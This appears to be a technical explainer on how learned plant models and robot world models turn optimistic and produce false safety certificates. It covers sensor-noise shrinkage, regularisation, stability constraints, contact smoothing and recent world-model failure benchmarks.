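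With noise, the size of the test signal matters. If the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the engineer records 400 steps, a test signal with the same standard deviation lets the engineer estimate *a* with a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to show that *a* exceeds 1. With a signal a tenth as large, the standard error is about 0.15, so the engineer still couldn't tell a stable plant from an unstable one.

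Test signals fix the problem only over the range of x where the engineer applies them. With x between −3 and 3, signals no larger than 0.1 would never push the total input beyond 1, so the fit would give a = 1.1 and b = 1 with no limit on u. This model, from the first section, led to a false certificate for starts between 10 and 12. Recordings from larger values of x, positive or negative, would show the limit, as long as the logs contain both the push the controller requested and the push the motor delivered.

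Closed-loop identification means fitting a model to data from a plant under control. Gevers's survey *Modelling, Identification and Control* explains that researchers preferred to avoid it until the late 1980s. They changed their minds because a model meant for control design has to be accurate under control, and accuracy without control is a poor guide to that. In one of the survey's two examples, two plants differ only by an extra lag of a tenth of a second in one of them, and they respond almost identically to a constant push. Under a controller with a gain of 100, one settles smoothly and the other overshoots by more than half. In the other example, one plant settles by itself after a constant push and the other keeps moving for as long as the push lasts, but under the same controller their responses are almost indistinguishable. So a plant that is safe when left alone may look almost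 the same in closed-loop logs as one that is not, which is the problem in the running example.

Gevers remarks that process engineers never liked opening the loop and applying special test signals, and welcomed methods that used ordinary closed-loop data. But such data determine the plant only if something besides the state moves the input. Besides the noise, the loop equations in Gevers's *Identification and Validation for Robust Control* include two outside signals, a reference that the plant should follow and a disturbance added to the input. If operators change the reference often, it can serve as a test signal. In the running example, both signals are zero.

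The same chapter distinguishes three loops that are easy to confuse in a safety proof. The data come from the plant with its present controller, the design uses the model with a new controller, and the machine will run as the plant with the new controller. Gevers describes schemes that alternate between fitting a model and redesigning the controller. These schemes can end in instability, so researchers limited how far each new controller may depart from the last. In the table above, the model's error grows in proportion to the change in k, which shows why such limits help.

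A second safeguard is to design for every model consistent with the data. For the running logs, these are all the pairs (a, b) with a = 0.8 + 0.3b, so the closed-loop factor for u = −kx is 0.8 + (0.3 − k)b. Suppose the engineer knows from the motor's specification that b lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.25, the factor is then at most 0.9, and the proof succeeds for every model in the set, including the true one. With the motor off (k = 0), the factor can reach 1.4, and the proof correctly fails.

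### Robot world models trained mostly on successes

Much of the recent evidence on failures missing from training data comes from robot world models, which are large learned simulators that predict, often as video, the results of a robot's actions. Engineers use them to estimate how often a policy (a robot's controller, usually itself a neural network) succeeds, to choose between policies and to generate training data. These uses produce statistics over simulated runs rather than formal proofs, but the models are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, so studies of them show how missing failures affect a model's predictions.

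To measure optimism directly, Yang and colleagues take a successful action sequence and alter it in one of six ways that should make it fail, such as halving the grip force or opening the hand while it carries the object. The world model then generates a video from the same first image and the altered actions. Optimism bias is the probability that the video shows success when the true outcome is failure. They report its complement, failure preservation, so a higher score is better.

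Six of the 12 model configurations take motor commands, as a learned plant model does, and they scored between 12.8 and 48.7 out of 100 on failure preservation. The other six take written instructions and scored between 30.8 and 87.2, but their task was easier because the instruction describes the fault, for example that the robot lets go of the apple too early. Further training of one command-driven model on successful demonstrations raised its task completion under normal actions from 14 to 92 but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. A version seven times as large scored 12.8 on failure preservation both before and after such training.

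Two things make these scores hard to interpret. A model that completes only 14% of normal tasks will often show failure for the wrong reasons, so part of the fall from 48.7 to 23.1 may reflect greater competence. Also, Yang and colleagues assume, without executing them, that the altered actions fail. When Xu and colleagues applied the same six kinds of alteration to tasks in LIBERO, a robot-arm simulator, and ran the altered sequences, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. When they weakened the grip, none of 56 sequences failed at a severity of 0.4 on their scale, and 40 failed at 0.6. The robots and tasks differ from those in MiraBench, but some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as optimism may be correct.

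### Adding verified failures

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, uses the executed sequences to repair world models. It keeps a demonstration's actions up to a chosen moment, alters the rest, runs the result in simulation or on a robot, and records whether the task succeeded. The model then trains further on the sequences that failed and those that still succeeded, together with the ordinary data. These counterfactual examples show what different actions do from the same starting situation. A test signal gives the same kind of information about a plant.

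The simulated experiments used a model that assigns each planned action sequence a value, with higher values meaning success is more likely. Optimism is the share of verified failures with a value above 0.5. On 484 verified failures in the LIBERO-Goal suite, optimism was 80% after ordinary further training. The average value was 0.602 for failing actions and 0.605 for successful ones, so the values barely distinguished the two. Across four models trained with CureWM, optimism ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. In the main one, the average value fell to 0.300 for failing actions but only to 0.582 for successful ones. The share of successes that this model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

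Failures alone don't explain the improvement. The ordinary training set already contained 300 failed runs among its 2,000 records, and repeating these more often left optimism at 78%. Xu and colleagues also compared 140 counterfactual failures with 140 new failures from the robot's own policy. They kept the number of failures per task, the successful examples and the length of training the same.

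| Measure | No added failures | Policy failures added | Counterfactual failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 79% | 67% | 47% |
| Mean value, failing actions | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.463 |
| Mean value, successful actions | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.587 |
| Gap between the two means | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy failures lowered the value of almost everything, while training on the counterfactual failures mostly lowered the value of actions that fail. This fits the identifiability argument, because a model can attribute an ordinary failure to the situation and ignore the action. But the test favours the counterfactual data, since its 484 failures come from the same six kinds of alteration as the counterfactual training examples. Xu and colleagues say that differences in the type and timing of failures may also contribute.

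Another test of the repair used a real robot arm that picks up and places a cup, with a model that generates video. A prediction counted as optimistic if it was closer to the recording of a success than to the recording of the failure that actually followed. Over two evaluations, this happened for 27 of 30 failing action sequences after training on successes alone, and for 10 of 30 after CureWM. The distance measure seems to exaggerate optimism. In the first evaluation, it counted 13 of 15 predictions as optimistic before the repair and 6 of 15 after, while human raters saw success in 8 of the 15 videos before and none after. The raters' judgments still support the finding that the repair reduced optimism, but the evidence covers one robot and a few dozen cases.

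*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five pretrained world models predict the motion of objects when a grasp goes wrong. The baseline copied the first image and so predicted no motion. The best model's error in object position was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse. The models' predictions left objects near where they started even when the robot had pushed or turned them. This error would be optimistic in a proof that an object stays away from a shelf edge.

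To supply the missing experience, Zhao and colleagues built the Reforge dataset of 62,425 trajectories, nearly all simulated. They shifted the position, angle or closing time of successful grasps, which produced 13,577 trajectories involving failure. Training one model on a selection in which about half the segments came from failed runs cut its object error by 25%, and two extra training objectives brought the reduction to 28%. But another model's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels after training on the same data, although its predictions of the gripper improved.

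When half the training examples showed the gripper closing without securing the object, the error on such contacts was 18.0% lower than after training on successful holding alone. But training only on successful holding gave the best predictions for firmly held objects, so an engineer who replaces successes with failures may lose accuracy in normal operation. A shortage of failures can't fully explain the first model's poor predictions, because before this training its error was almost as large on clips without failures (8.67 pixels) as on clips with them (9.44).

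In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the problem success bias. A model trained only on expert demonstrations places failed outcomes close to successful ones in its internal representation. The researchers collect a wide range of coarse mistakes by disturbing a simulator, for example with noisy control or misplaced objects. They also collect near misses, such as letting go slightly too early, from half-trained versions of the policy. They pretrain on 2,000 successes and 2,000 failures for LIBERO, and on 300 successes and 60 failures for their real robot. The finished policy succeeded in 98.4% of LIBERO tasks, against 97.2% for a comparable method trained only on expert data. This is indirect evidence about optimism, because the policy's success rate also depends on the later training stages.

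### Models that err towards failure

Training on successes doesn't always make a model optimistic. On the LIBERO-10 suite, Xu and colleagues found that the CureWM model marked nearly everything as a failure, giving a value above 0.5 to only 2.51% of verified failures and 0.6% of successes. Models without CureWM's training did the same. One likely reason is that the training data multiply the target value by 0.99 for each step remaining before success. An action sequence more than about 69 steps from success therefore has a target below 0.5 even if it is certain to succeed, and LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks.

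A low optimism score is also easy to produce by accident. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model was less optimistic than the properly trained one on the failures in its training data (10.3% against 16.9%), but it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147. An auditor who sees a fall in optimism should therefore also ask how often the model wrongly predicts failure for successful actions.

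Davies and colleagues found a different kind of pessimism when they compared world models with the LIBERO simulator. They ran eight versions of a policy, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% in the simulator, from the same 300 starting states in each world model. A publicly released video model, fine-tuned on LIBERO data, underrated the three strongest versions by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. Their own model, PrimeSim, trained on a much larger set of demonstrations, ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average. Because the reference was a simulator, the comparison doesn't show how accurately either model would predict success rates on a real robot.

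This kind of pessimism would lead an engineer to reject good policies, but it doesn't make a world model safe to rely on. A model can predict too many failures overall and still predict success from starting states where the robot fails. Success rates are totals over many starting states, so they don't show whether the model and the simulator failed from the same ones.

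## How fitting a model smooths away danger

A fitted model can be optimistic even when the recordings cover every state and input that the proof relies on. Training minimises average error, often while favouring small weights or stable behaviour. Sensor noise, unpredictable outcomes and this bias can each make the model's motion milder than the plant's. In the running example, an error of less than 2% in the growth factor is enough to produce a false certificate.

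### How sensor noise hides growth

Suppose the engineer now has better recordings, from many short runs with random starts between −3 and 3 and random inputs that don't depend on the state. The engineer also knows that the motor can't push harder than 1. Only the sensor is imperfect, and each reading is the true x plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else.

Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the a and b that best predict the next reading from the present reading and the input. Because the inputs don't depend on the state, the fitted a equals the covariance of the present and next readings (a measure of how they vary together) divided by the variance of the present reading. The next reading is ax + u plus a fresh sensor error. Neither u nor the fresh error varies with the present reading, so the covariance is a times the variance of x. The variance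 of the present reading is larger than that of x, because it includes the sensor error. If r is the noise variance divided by the state variance, then

fitted a = a/(1 + r).

The fitted b is still correct. The table shows the result for a = 1.1. The last column gives the distance at which the model's outward drift equals the motor's full push, so in the model the controller can bring the system back from any closer start.

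| r | Fitted a | Limit of recovery on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.089 | 11.2 |
| 0.02 | 1.078 | 12.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.048 | 21.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.000 | none |
| 0.15 | 0.957 | none |

At r = 0.10 the model has no drift, and at r = 0.15 it returns to the middle with the motor off. But a safety proof for starts within 12 already wrongly succeeds once r passes about 0.015. If starts are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the state variance is 3, so a sensor error with a standard deviation of 0.22 is enough to push r past that value.

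Good control makes the problem worse because it keeps the state variance small. In the earlier logs under u = −0.3x, the test signal and the plant's own noise each had a standard deviation of 0.1. If the sensor error is the same size and the controller acts on the readings, the formula still applies, because the input carries no information about x beyond the reading. The state then varies with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so r is 0.17 and the fitted a is 0.94. The standard error is about 0.04 after 400 steps and 0.013 after 4,000. With the longer recording, the engineer would have strong statistical evidence that an unstable plant is stable.

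Neural networks' predictions shrink in the same way. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with thousands of weights on 1,000 examples of y = 2x with noisy x. Its predictions shrank by the factor 1/(1 + r), where r is the noise variance divided by the signal variance. They covered about 0.9 of their true range when the noise had a third of the signal's standard deviation, and about half when the two standard deviations were equal. Ting's earlier paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), found that curved fits can shrink more than simple theory predicts when the noise is larger than the signal.

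Ting's tests used a fixed relation between input and output. For dynamics, some of the clearest evidence comes from fluid mechanics, where researchers fit a linear map from each snapshot of a flow to the next and read growth rates from it. In *De-biasing the dynamic mode decomposition for applied Koopman spectral analysis*, Hemati, Rowley and colleagues (2015) simulated a system with two patterns of motion that grew by factors of 1.02 and 1.04 per step. They fit the system 200 times with fresh sensor noise, and least squares classified both patterns as decaying every time. Kuang and Lin (2025) derive a similar downward bias for nonlinear plants in *Debiasing Continuous-time Nonlinear Autoregressions* and write that recent work on these fitting methods has largely overlooked it.

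Shrinkage can also make a model pessimistic, as when it reduces the coefficient of a spring that pulls the state back. Neural dynamics models can err in either direction too. *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics* (2025) compares three models of a damped double pendulum, trained on positions with 10% noise. One diverged to values around 10³³, and another settled almost immediately instead of swinging. An engineer would notice the divergence, but the model that settled would easily pass a safety proof.

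### Why more data and held-out tests don't help

The formula for the fitted a doesn't contain the number of recorded steps, so a longer recording doesn't remove the error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations*, split this error into two parts. One part comes from noise multiplied by quantities unrelated to it, and it averages out as the recording gets longer. The other comes from the sensor noise multiplied by itself. Squares are never negative, so their sum grows in proportion to the data, and the error it causes doesn't shrink. Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, found in simulations of an oscillator that the error of least squares stopped falling as they added samples.

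Held-out readings from the same sensor favour the wrong model. For r = 0.15 the sensor error has variance 0.45, and a model with growth factor g and the correct b has an average squared error of

3(1.1 − g)² + 0.45g² + 0.45

on held-out readings. The first term is the model's real error, the second comes from the sensor error in the present reading, and the third from the error in the next one. The true factor, 1.1, scores 0.994. The wrong factor, 0.957, scores 0.923, which is 7% better.

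The wrong model fits the noisy readings better because a reading far from the middle is more likely to contain an outward sensor error than an inward one. The true state is therefore usually closer to the middle than the reading, and a milder prediction is right on average. But the safety proof applies the model to the true state, where the milder prediction is wrong. A few test runs with a much better sensor would show this. On exact states, the wrong model has a mean squared error of 0.062, while the true formula has none.

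### Corrections for sensor noise

The instrumental-variable method replaces one of the two noisy factors in the calculation with a reading whose error is unrelated. An earlier reading will do:

fitted a = (sum of next × previous reading) / (sum of present × previous reading).

Suppose the motor is off and a run passes through x, 1.1x and 1.21x. The three sensor errors are unrelated, so they drop out of the averages. The top averages 1.21 × 3 = 3.63 and the bottom averages 1.1 × 3 = 3.30, so their ratio is 1.1. Kuang and Lin adapt the idea to nonlinear plants by estimating the state twice, once from the odd-numbered readings and once from the even-numbered ones, so the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

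Bias compensation subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the readings. The engineer can measure the noise variance by recording the sensor while the plant is locked in place. At r = 0.15, the covariance is 3.30 and the variance of the readings is 3.45. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.45 from 3.45 leaves 3.00, so the estimate is 3.30/3.00 = 1.1. An engineer who estimated the noise variance as 0.30 would get 1.048 and still certify every start within 12. Overestimating the noise gives a pessimistic model, so it is safer to round the noise variance up.

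Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of both methods shrinks as one over the square root of the recording length, as it does with a perfect sensor. Bias compensation also needs an accurate noise estimate, though larger inputs reduce the effect of errors in that estimate. The theorems assume the plant is stable without control, so they don't cover a = 1.1, although the averages above hold for the short runs.

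Hemati and colleagues use total least squares, which allows for errors in both the current and next snapshots. In their example it correctly identified both patterns as growing. Dawson and colleagues fit the data both forwards and backwards in time and take the geometric mean of the two results. The backward fit overestimates growth, and the mean cancels the bias if the state has the same variance before and after a step. In the running example the variance grows, so at r = 0.10 the method gives 1.091 instead of 1.1 and puts the limit of recovery at 11.0 instead of 10.

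Ting treats every true input to a neural network as an unknown and estimates it together with the weights, penalising estimates far from the readings. This removed the compression for networks with one input, even when the noise was as large as the signal. With three related inputs at that noise level, predictions recovered about 0.7 of the true range, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network. The method needs known noise sizes, and Ting tested it on static relations. In a plant, each reading is the output of one step and the input of the next, so both steps would have to share one estimate of the state.

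### Short recordings near the stability limit

Least squares can underestimate growth even with a perfect sensor, if the recording is short and the closed loop is close to the boundary between decay and growth. Under the weak controller u = −0.1x, the plant's closed-loop factor is exactly 1, so next x = x + w, where w is the plant's own random noise. Suppose a recording starts at zero. The fitted factor is too low whenever the sum of x × w over the recording is negative. Because (x + w)² = x² + 2xw + w², adding up the steps gives

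sum of xw = ½(final x² − sum of w²).

Suppose a plant's state follows a random walk, so the true factor multiplying the state at each step is 1. The fitted factor falls below 1 if the final state is within about one standard deviation of the start, which happens 68% of the time with normally distributed noise. On average the fitted factor is too low by about 1.8 divided by the number of steps, so fitting to 50 steps gives about 0.96. A proof based on that model would show steady decay, although the real plant wanders without limit.

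Longer recordings remove this bias. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2017), in *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems*, prove that least squares becomes accurate on most unstable plants if the sensor is perfect. They also show that control can require a very accurate model. In a simulated plant with three state variables, a 3% error in one number in the model led to a controller that destabilised the plant.

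### Averaging over different outcomes

A model trained on squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot nudges an object that either stays put or slides 10 cm, with equal probability, and nothing in the recorded state shows which will happen. A prediction of p cm has an average squared error of ½p² + ½(10 − p)², which is smallest at p = 5. More data would only bring the prediction closer to 5 cm. If the safety limit is 8 cm, a proof based on this prediction passes with 3 cm to spare, but the object exceeds the limit half the time. The mean stays under 8 cm until the probability of a slide reaches 80%.

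The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the road slopes, and the slope pushes the vehicle by 3.2 per step, to the left on half the roads and to the right on the other half. If the slope isn't in the recorded state, the fitted push is zero. The first section showed that a constant outward push of 3.2 carries a vehicle that starts at 12 past 15 at the seventh step, even with no limit on u. So a start at 12 is unsafe on half the roads, but the proof classifies it as safe on all of them.

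A probabilistic model predicts a distribution instead of a single value, and is trained to give high probability to the observed outcomes. For the sliding object, a bell curve fitted this way has a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. It puts the chance of passing 8 cm at 27%, when the real chance is 50%. A model that can represent two peaks gets 50%. Either distribution improves on the mean alone only if the proof uses it. A verifier that uses only the mean still predicts a slide of 5 cm and judges the object safe. One that covers the bell curve's central 95% has to allow for 14.8 cm, so the proof correctly fails.

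A probabilistic model can have the right distribution for every single step and still be badly optimistic about a whole run. If it draws the road's push independently at each step, a run starting at 12 passes 15 within seven steps only when all seven pushes point outwards, which has a 1 in 128 chance. The real chance is one half, because the slope doesn't change along the road, so all seven pushes point the same way.

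Learned noise can also hide an error in the dynamics. *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics* (2026) jointly fits a network and a density-dependent noise level to population data. Its intervals were well calibrated, but the paper notes that the dynamics and the noise can trade off. A model used in a safety proof might treat real outward drift as zero-mean noise.

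### Weight decay and slope limits

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. In the running example, with a perfect sensor, adding λa² to the average squared error gives a fitted a of 1.1/(1 + λ/3). This is the shrinkage formula with λ/3 in place of r. Weight decay shrinks a just as sensor noise does, so it can't correct for the noise. Ting found that varying the strength of weight decay left the compression unchanged.

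The penalty also shrinks b, which makes the model pessimistic because it underestimates the motor. With λ = 0.05, shrinking a alone would move the limit of recovery from 10 to 12.2. Shrinking both moves it only to 10.6 if the recorded inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect also depends on which quantity the network predicts. Many dynamics models predict the change in x, so the penalty pulls them towards predicting that x stays where it is. It can weaken the drift but can't turn it into decay.

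Some training methods limit how steeply the network's output can change with its input. This slows the growth of prediction errors over a long horizon and tightens the verifier's bounds. But if the limit is below the plant's true slope, the model loses some of the plant's instability. If the slope with respect to x can't exceed 1, the best fit to the running plant is next x = x + u, which has no drift.

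### Models that are stable by construction

Other methods guarantee a stable model whatever the data. This guarantee is useful because, as *Kernel-Based Learning of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) points out, most learning procedures can produce an unstable model even from a stable plant. *Specialized Interior Point Algorithm for Stable Nonlinear System Identification* (2018) compares methods on a simulated pair of masses joined by springs and dampers. One standard method fitted models to 30 noisy datasets, and 73% of those models diverged in simulation. The method that guaranteed stability had the lowest median error. *LILAD* (2025) calls stable models a top priority for safety-critical use.

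That advice is sound if the plant is stable. The example plant isn't, and a rule that keeps a at or below 0.99 gives a = 0.99. The typical error is only 0.19 on states between −3 and 3, which moderate sensor noise would hide. A proof that the model is safe with the motor off then succeeds because of the rule. On the earlier logs, recorded under u = −0.3x, the rule doesn't reduce accuracy, because every pair (a, b) with a = 0.8 + 0.3b fits them equally well. The rule excludes the true pair but leaves many wrong ones.

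Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, write that such constraints ensure good behaviour "*whatever the case*", so the model's stability is no evidence that the plant is stable. *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) proves a contraction bound for a learned model with control inputs and unknown disturbances. Contraction means that trajectories under the same input move closer together. In the running example, the distance between the plant's trajectories grows by a tenth at every step.

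A weaker constraint can preserve real instability in the learned model. *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics* (2022) requires only that bounded inputs produce bounded outputs in a certain sense. Its test plant has two stable resting points with an unstable one between them. The constrained network recovered all three, while ordinary networks failed to find both stable points. A rule that forced every trajectory to one resting point would have erased the unstable one.

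*Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics* (2018) proposes another option, which is to require that some controller could stabilise the model. Near the middle, this allows the true formula of the plant in the running example, with a = 1.1 and b = 1. Beyond 10, no controller can bring the plant back, so applying the requirement there would push the model away from the truth. A follow-up, *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (2019), tested the method on a simulated aircraft. The model trained with the requirement had almost the same validation error as one trained without it but performed much better in use. This also means that validation error can't be used to detect when such a requirement does harm.

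An auditor should therefore ask which constraints the training imposed and what evidence, apart from the model, shows that the plant obeys them. A stability constraint, for example, follows from physics for a damped pendulum with no motor, but is false for a plant that needs its controller to stay upright.

### Training for tight reachable sets

Shen and Chou build a more direct preference for easy proofs into training, using a reachability tool fast enough to run at each training step. The tool pushes a small box around a recorded state through the network under the recorded inputs, then adds up the widths of the boxes over all prediction steps and state variables. The training loss is the prediction error plus a weight times the logarithm of one plus this total. Training starts with one-step predictions and a large starting box, then lengthens the horizon and shrinks the box.

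The penalty can make boxes narrower in two ways. It can favour networks that the verifier bounds more tightly, which does no harm. It can also make the model's nearby trajectories spread less than the plant's, which makes the model optimistic. The running example shows the second effect by itself, since the bounds on a straight-line model are exact. After one step under a fixed input, a box of width 0.2 has width 0.2a, so the penalty favours a smaller a. With a penalty weight of 1 (chosen for illustration), the best fit is a = 1.073. The typical prediction error is below 0.05, yet the limit of recovery moves from 10 to 13.8, and a safety proof for starts within 12 wrongly succeeds. Unlike weight decay, this penalty doesn't shrink b, because the recorded inputs are fixed and add no width.

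Shen and Chou tested models and controllers trained this way on a simulated quadrotor and on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random starting boxes. Prediction and tracking were only slightly worse than with ordinary training, and the reachable sets were much tighter. In planning experiments, all methods did about equally well under small disturbances. Under large ones, planning with these models and their reachable sets succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinarily trained models. A model that was badly optimistic about the disturbed motion would probably have done worse, but success rates also depend on the planner and the controller.

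Shen and Chou didn't measure whether the penalty made predictions optimistic near the unsafe region, and they report no signed prediction error there. They ran 64 sampled starts from each box through the true dynamics and compared the volume the samples covered with the volume of the certified set. The sets from penalised training were closer to the sampled volumes, which suggests that much of the gain came from tighter bounds. But two sets can have the same volume and lie in different places, and an average over random starting boxes is weak evidence about the states next to an obstacle.

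An engineer who uses this penalty can train a second model without it and compare the two at the edge of the certified set. If the penalised model predicts less outward motion there, only recordings from the plant can show which model is right.

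## Contact, saturation and delay

Sensor noise or weight decay can cause a false certificate by shifting the running plant's growth factor a few per cent. Smoothing does more damage where the plant's behaviour changes sharply, because the model's error there can be as large as the change itself. Contact between bodies, actuator limits and loop delay can all cause such changes. A safe plant and an unsafe one may differ by a millimetre of position, a little tyre grip or a few hundredths of a second.

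### What a smooth fit does to contact

Suppose a robot's finger moves towards a cup on a shelf. The cup slides 10 cm if the finger touches it and otherwise stays where it is. Let s be the distance in centimetres by which the finger passes the point of contact, so the cup's motion jumps from 0 to 10 cm at s = 0. A network with a limit on its slope can't reproduce this jump. If the slope can't exceed 5, the best fit is a straight line from 0 at s = −1 to 10 at s = 1, which predicts 5 cm at the point of contact.

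Suppose safety requires the cup to move less than 8 cm. The model's prediction stays below 8 cm until s = 0.6, so a proof accepts every motion that overshoots by less than 6 mm, though each of these actually sends the cup 10 cm. When the finger stops short of the cup, the model is pessimistic and predicts that the cup moves. The two errors average to zero over all motions, but the proof's conclusion is still false for the plant.

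Real surfaces deform slightly on impact, so they don't produce a perfect jump. Their stiffness is the force needed per unit of deformation. If k is the stiffness divided by the mass of the moving body, an impact lasts roughly 1/√k seconds, which is 20 milliseconds for k = 2,500 and 100 milliseconds for k = 100. Ignoring damping, a 1 kg body hitting the surface at 1 metre per second meets a peak force of √k newtons, or 50 newtons on the stiffer surface and 10 on the softer one. A network that spreads an impact over too long a time behaves like the softer surface. A proof that the force stays below 30 newtons therefore succeeds on that model, even though the claim is false for the stiff plant.

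Some engineers deliberately smooth contact, because many planning and training methods need to know how a small change in the command changes the outcome. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses a contact model that allows forces between bodies that are close but not touching, with a parameter that sets how sharp the transition is. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) gives the example of a pusher and an object on a line. In the true dynamics, the command has no effect on the object until the pusher touches it. After smoothing, a larger command always moves the object further. The smoothed model therefore gives the pusher some control from a distance, and a proof that the pusher can keep the object away from an edge might rely on that control. The paper bounds the difference between the smoothed and original dynamics so that its guarantee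 applies to the original.

### The 2021 stiffness experiment

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, tested how much stiffness alone degrades a learned model. They simulated a 10 cm cube falling, tumbling and coming to rest at three values of the stiffness k, with the same damping ratio, method of choosing starting states and measurement noise. For each stiffness, they generated 10,000 training trajectories and tuned a separate network to keep the comparison fair. The networks predicted the cube's next velocity from its last 16 states.

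Even a perfect model makes errors here because it starts from noisy measurements. Parmar and colleagues measured this unavoidable error by running the simulator itself from the noisy states.

| Stiffness k | Time scale of impact, 1/√k | Depth the cube sinks into the ground | Simulator's own mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20 ms | 12 mm | 0.0836 |
| 300 | 58 ms | 26 mm | 0.0110 |
| 100 | 100 ms | 40 mm | 0.0032 |

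The simulator's error is about 26 times as large for the stiffest cube as for the softest, but it accounted for only about half of the training error of networks trained on the stiffest cube. With plenty of data, the rest of the training error was nearly ten times as large for the stiffest cube as for the softest. Networks trained on 5,000 trajectories of the stiffest cube had a larger excess error than networks trained on 100 trajectories of either of the other two cubes.

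More data also helped models of the stiffest cube less. As the training set grew from 50 to 5,000 trajectories, the gap between training and test error shrank by a factor of more than 100 for the two softer cubes and by less than 10 for the stiffest. Over 50 steps, about a third of a second, the stiffest cube's models did worse with 5,000 trajectories than the softest cube's models did with 50.

Parmar and colleagues attribute much of this to a preference for smooth functions, which comes partly from the training algorithm and partly from penalties such as weight decay. Their tuning results fit this explanation, since the best setting had no weight decay for the stiffest cube and a little for the other two.

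Contact also makes outcomes sensitive to tiny differences. A block that lands on one corner tips left if its centre of mass is slightly to the left of the corner, and right if it is slightly to the right. If the offset is smaller than the sensor noise, a model trained on squared error has to average the two outcomes, as it did for the sliding object in the last section, and the average can look like a block that doesn't tip.

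The experiment is limited evidence about optimism because Parmar and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, and they tested one unpowered cube in simulation. It may also understate the problem. Their stiffest ground, close to the simulator's default, let the cube sink by about a tenth of its width, while real objects often deform too little to see. Contact may therefore already be too soft in training data from a simulator with default settings.

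Later networks handle contact better. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites work in which graph neural networks, which represent bodies as points joined by links, learned rigid contact, despite earlier suggestions that networks couldn't. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) reports that learned simulators of this kind can be more accurate than a conventional simulator with fitted parameters, even with fairly few real recordings. So the 2021 numbers, which describe general-purpose networks, aren't a limit on all learned models.

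### World models after contact begins

Video world models are less specialised, and the 2026 evidence suggests that they still fail at modelling contact. In their survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list contact modelling among the open problems and warn that a plausible video may fail to preserve contact.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) ran eight robot policies inside a video world model and had a vision-language model score the videos from 0 to 5. The scores correlated at 0.989 with the policies' results on real robots. Yet when the world model failed, the scene was typically stable until the robot touched something. After that, objects could fall apart or change into unrealistic shapes.

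The ranking can be right even if the model predicts contact badly, because policies can earn most of the marks for reaching the right object. A run gets 3 points if the video breaks down when the robot first touches the target and 4 if it breaks down later in the manipulation. On about 100 runs, the judge also scored roughly one point higher than people did, and it sometimes reported success or near success when hardly anything in the scene had changed.

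If the model shows a clean success that wouldn't happen, such as an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp, the error is more dangerous than an object falling apart because it is harder to notice. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by shifting the end point of recorded robot motions and asking three people to inspect the generated videos. Of 160 videos from its model after ordinary training, 48.12% showed an implausible interaction. The robot's own motion still followed the commands closely, with a similarity score of 0.87 out of 1, so an engineer who checked only the arm would have found little wrong.

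They then trained the model further on altered actions, using a second model trained on human labels to detect visible defects. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell to 6.25%, and the arm's score barely changed. In a separate test on three simulated two-armed tasks, the comparison model overestimated success most for policies that rarely succeeded. The line fitted to its predictions gives a success rate of about 9% where the true rate is zero. The improved model's line passes close to zero, and the model's average error in success rate was 7.08 percentage points, against 12.92 for the comparison model. However, the defect detector checks only whether a video looks physically possible. Such a video can still show the wrong outcome, particularly if the robot's hand hides the object.

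In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a conventional simulator to find small changes in an object's position, angle or size that changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They compared 60 such pairs of neighbouring settings with the predictions of seven world models. The models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). For example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the simulator, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points.

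A model that predicts 50% on both sides of the edge understates the change, which makes it pessimistic about the good setting and optimistic about the bad one, like the network that smoothed the cup's motion. A safety claim depends on the bad setting. When Zhang and colleagues reran the simulator as a check, the rerun got the direction of the change right in 95% to 100% of cases. The best world model for each kind of change was right in 59% to 76%, so randomness in the runs doesn't explain the gap.

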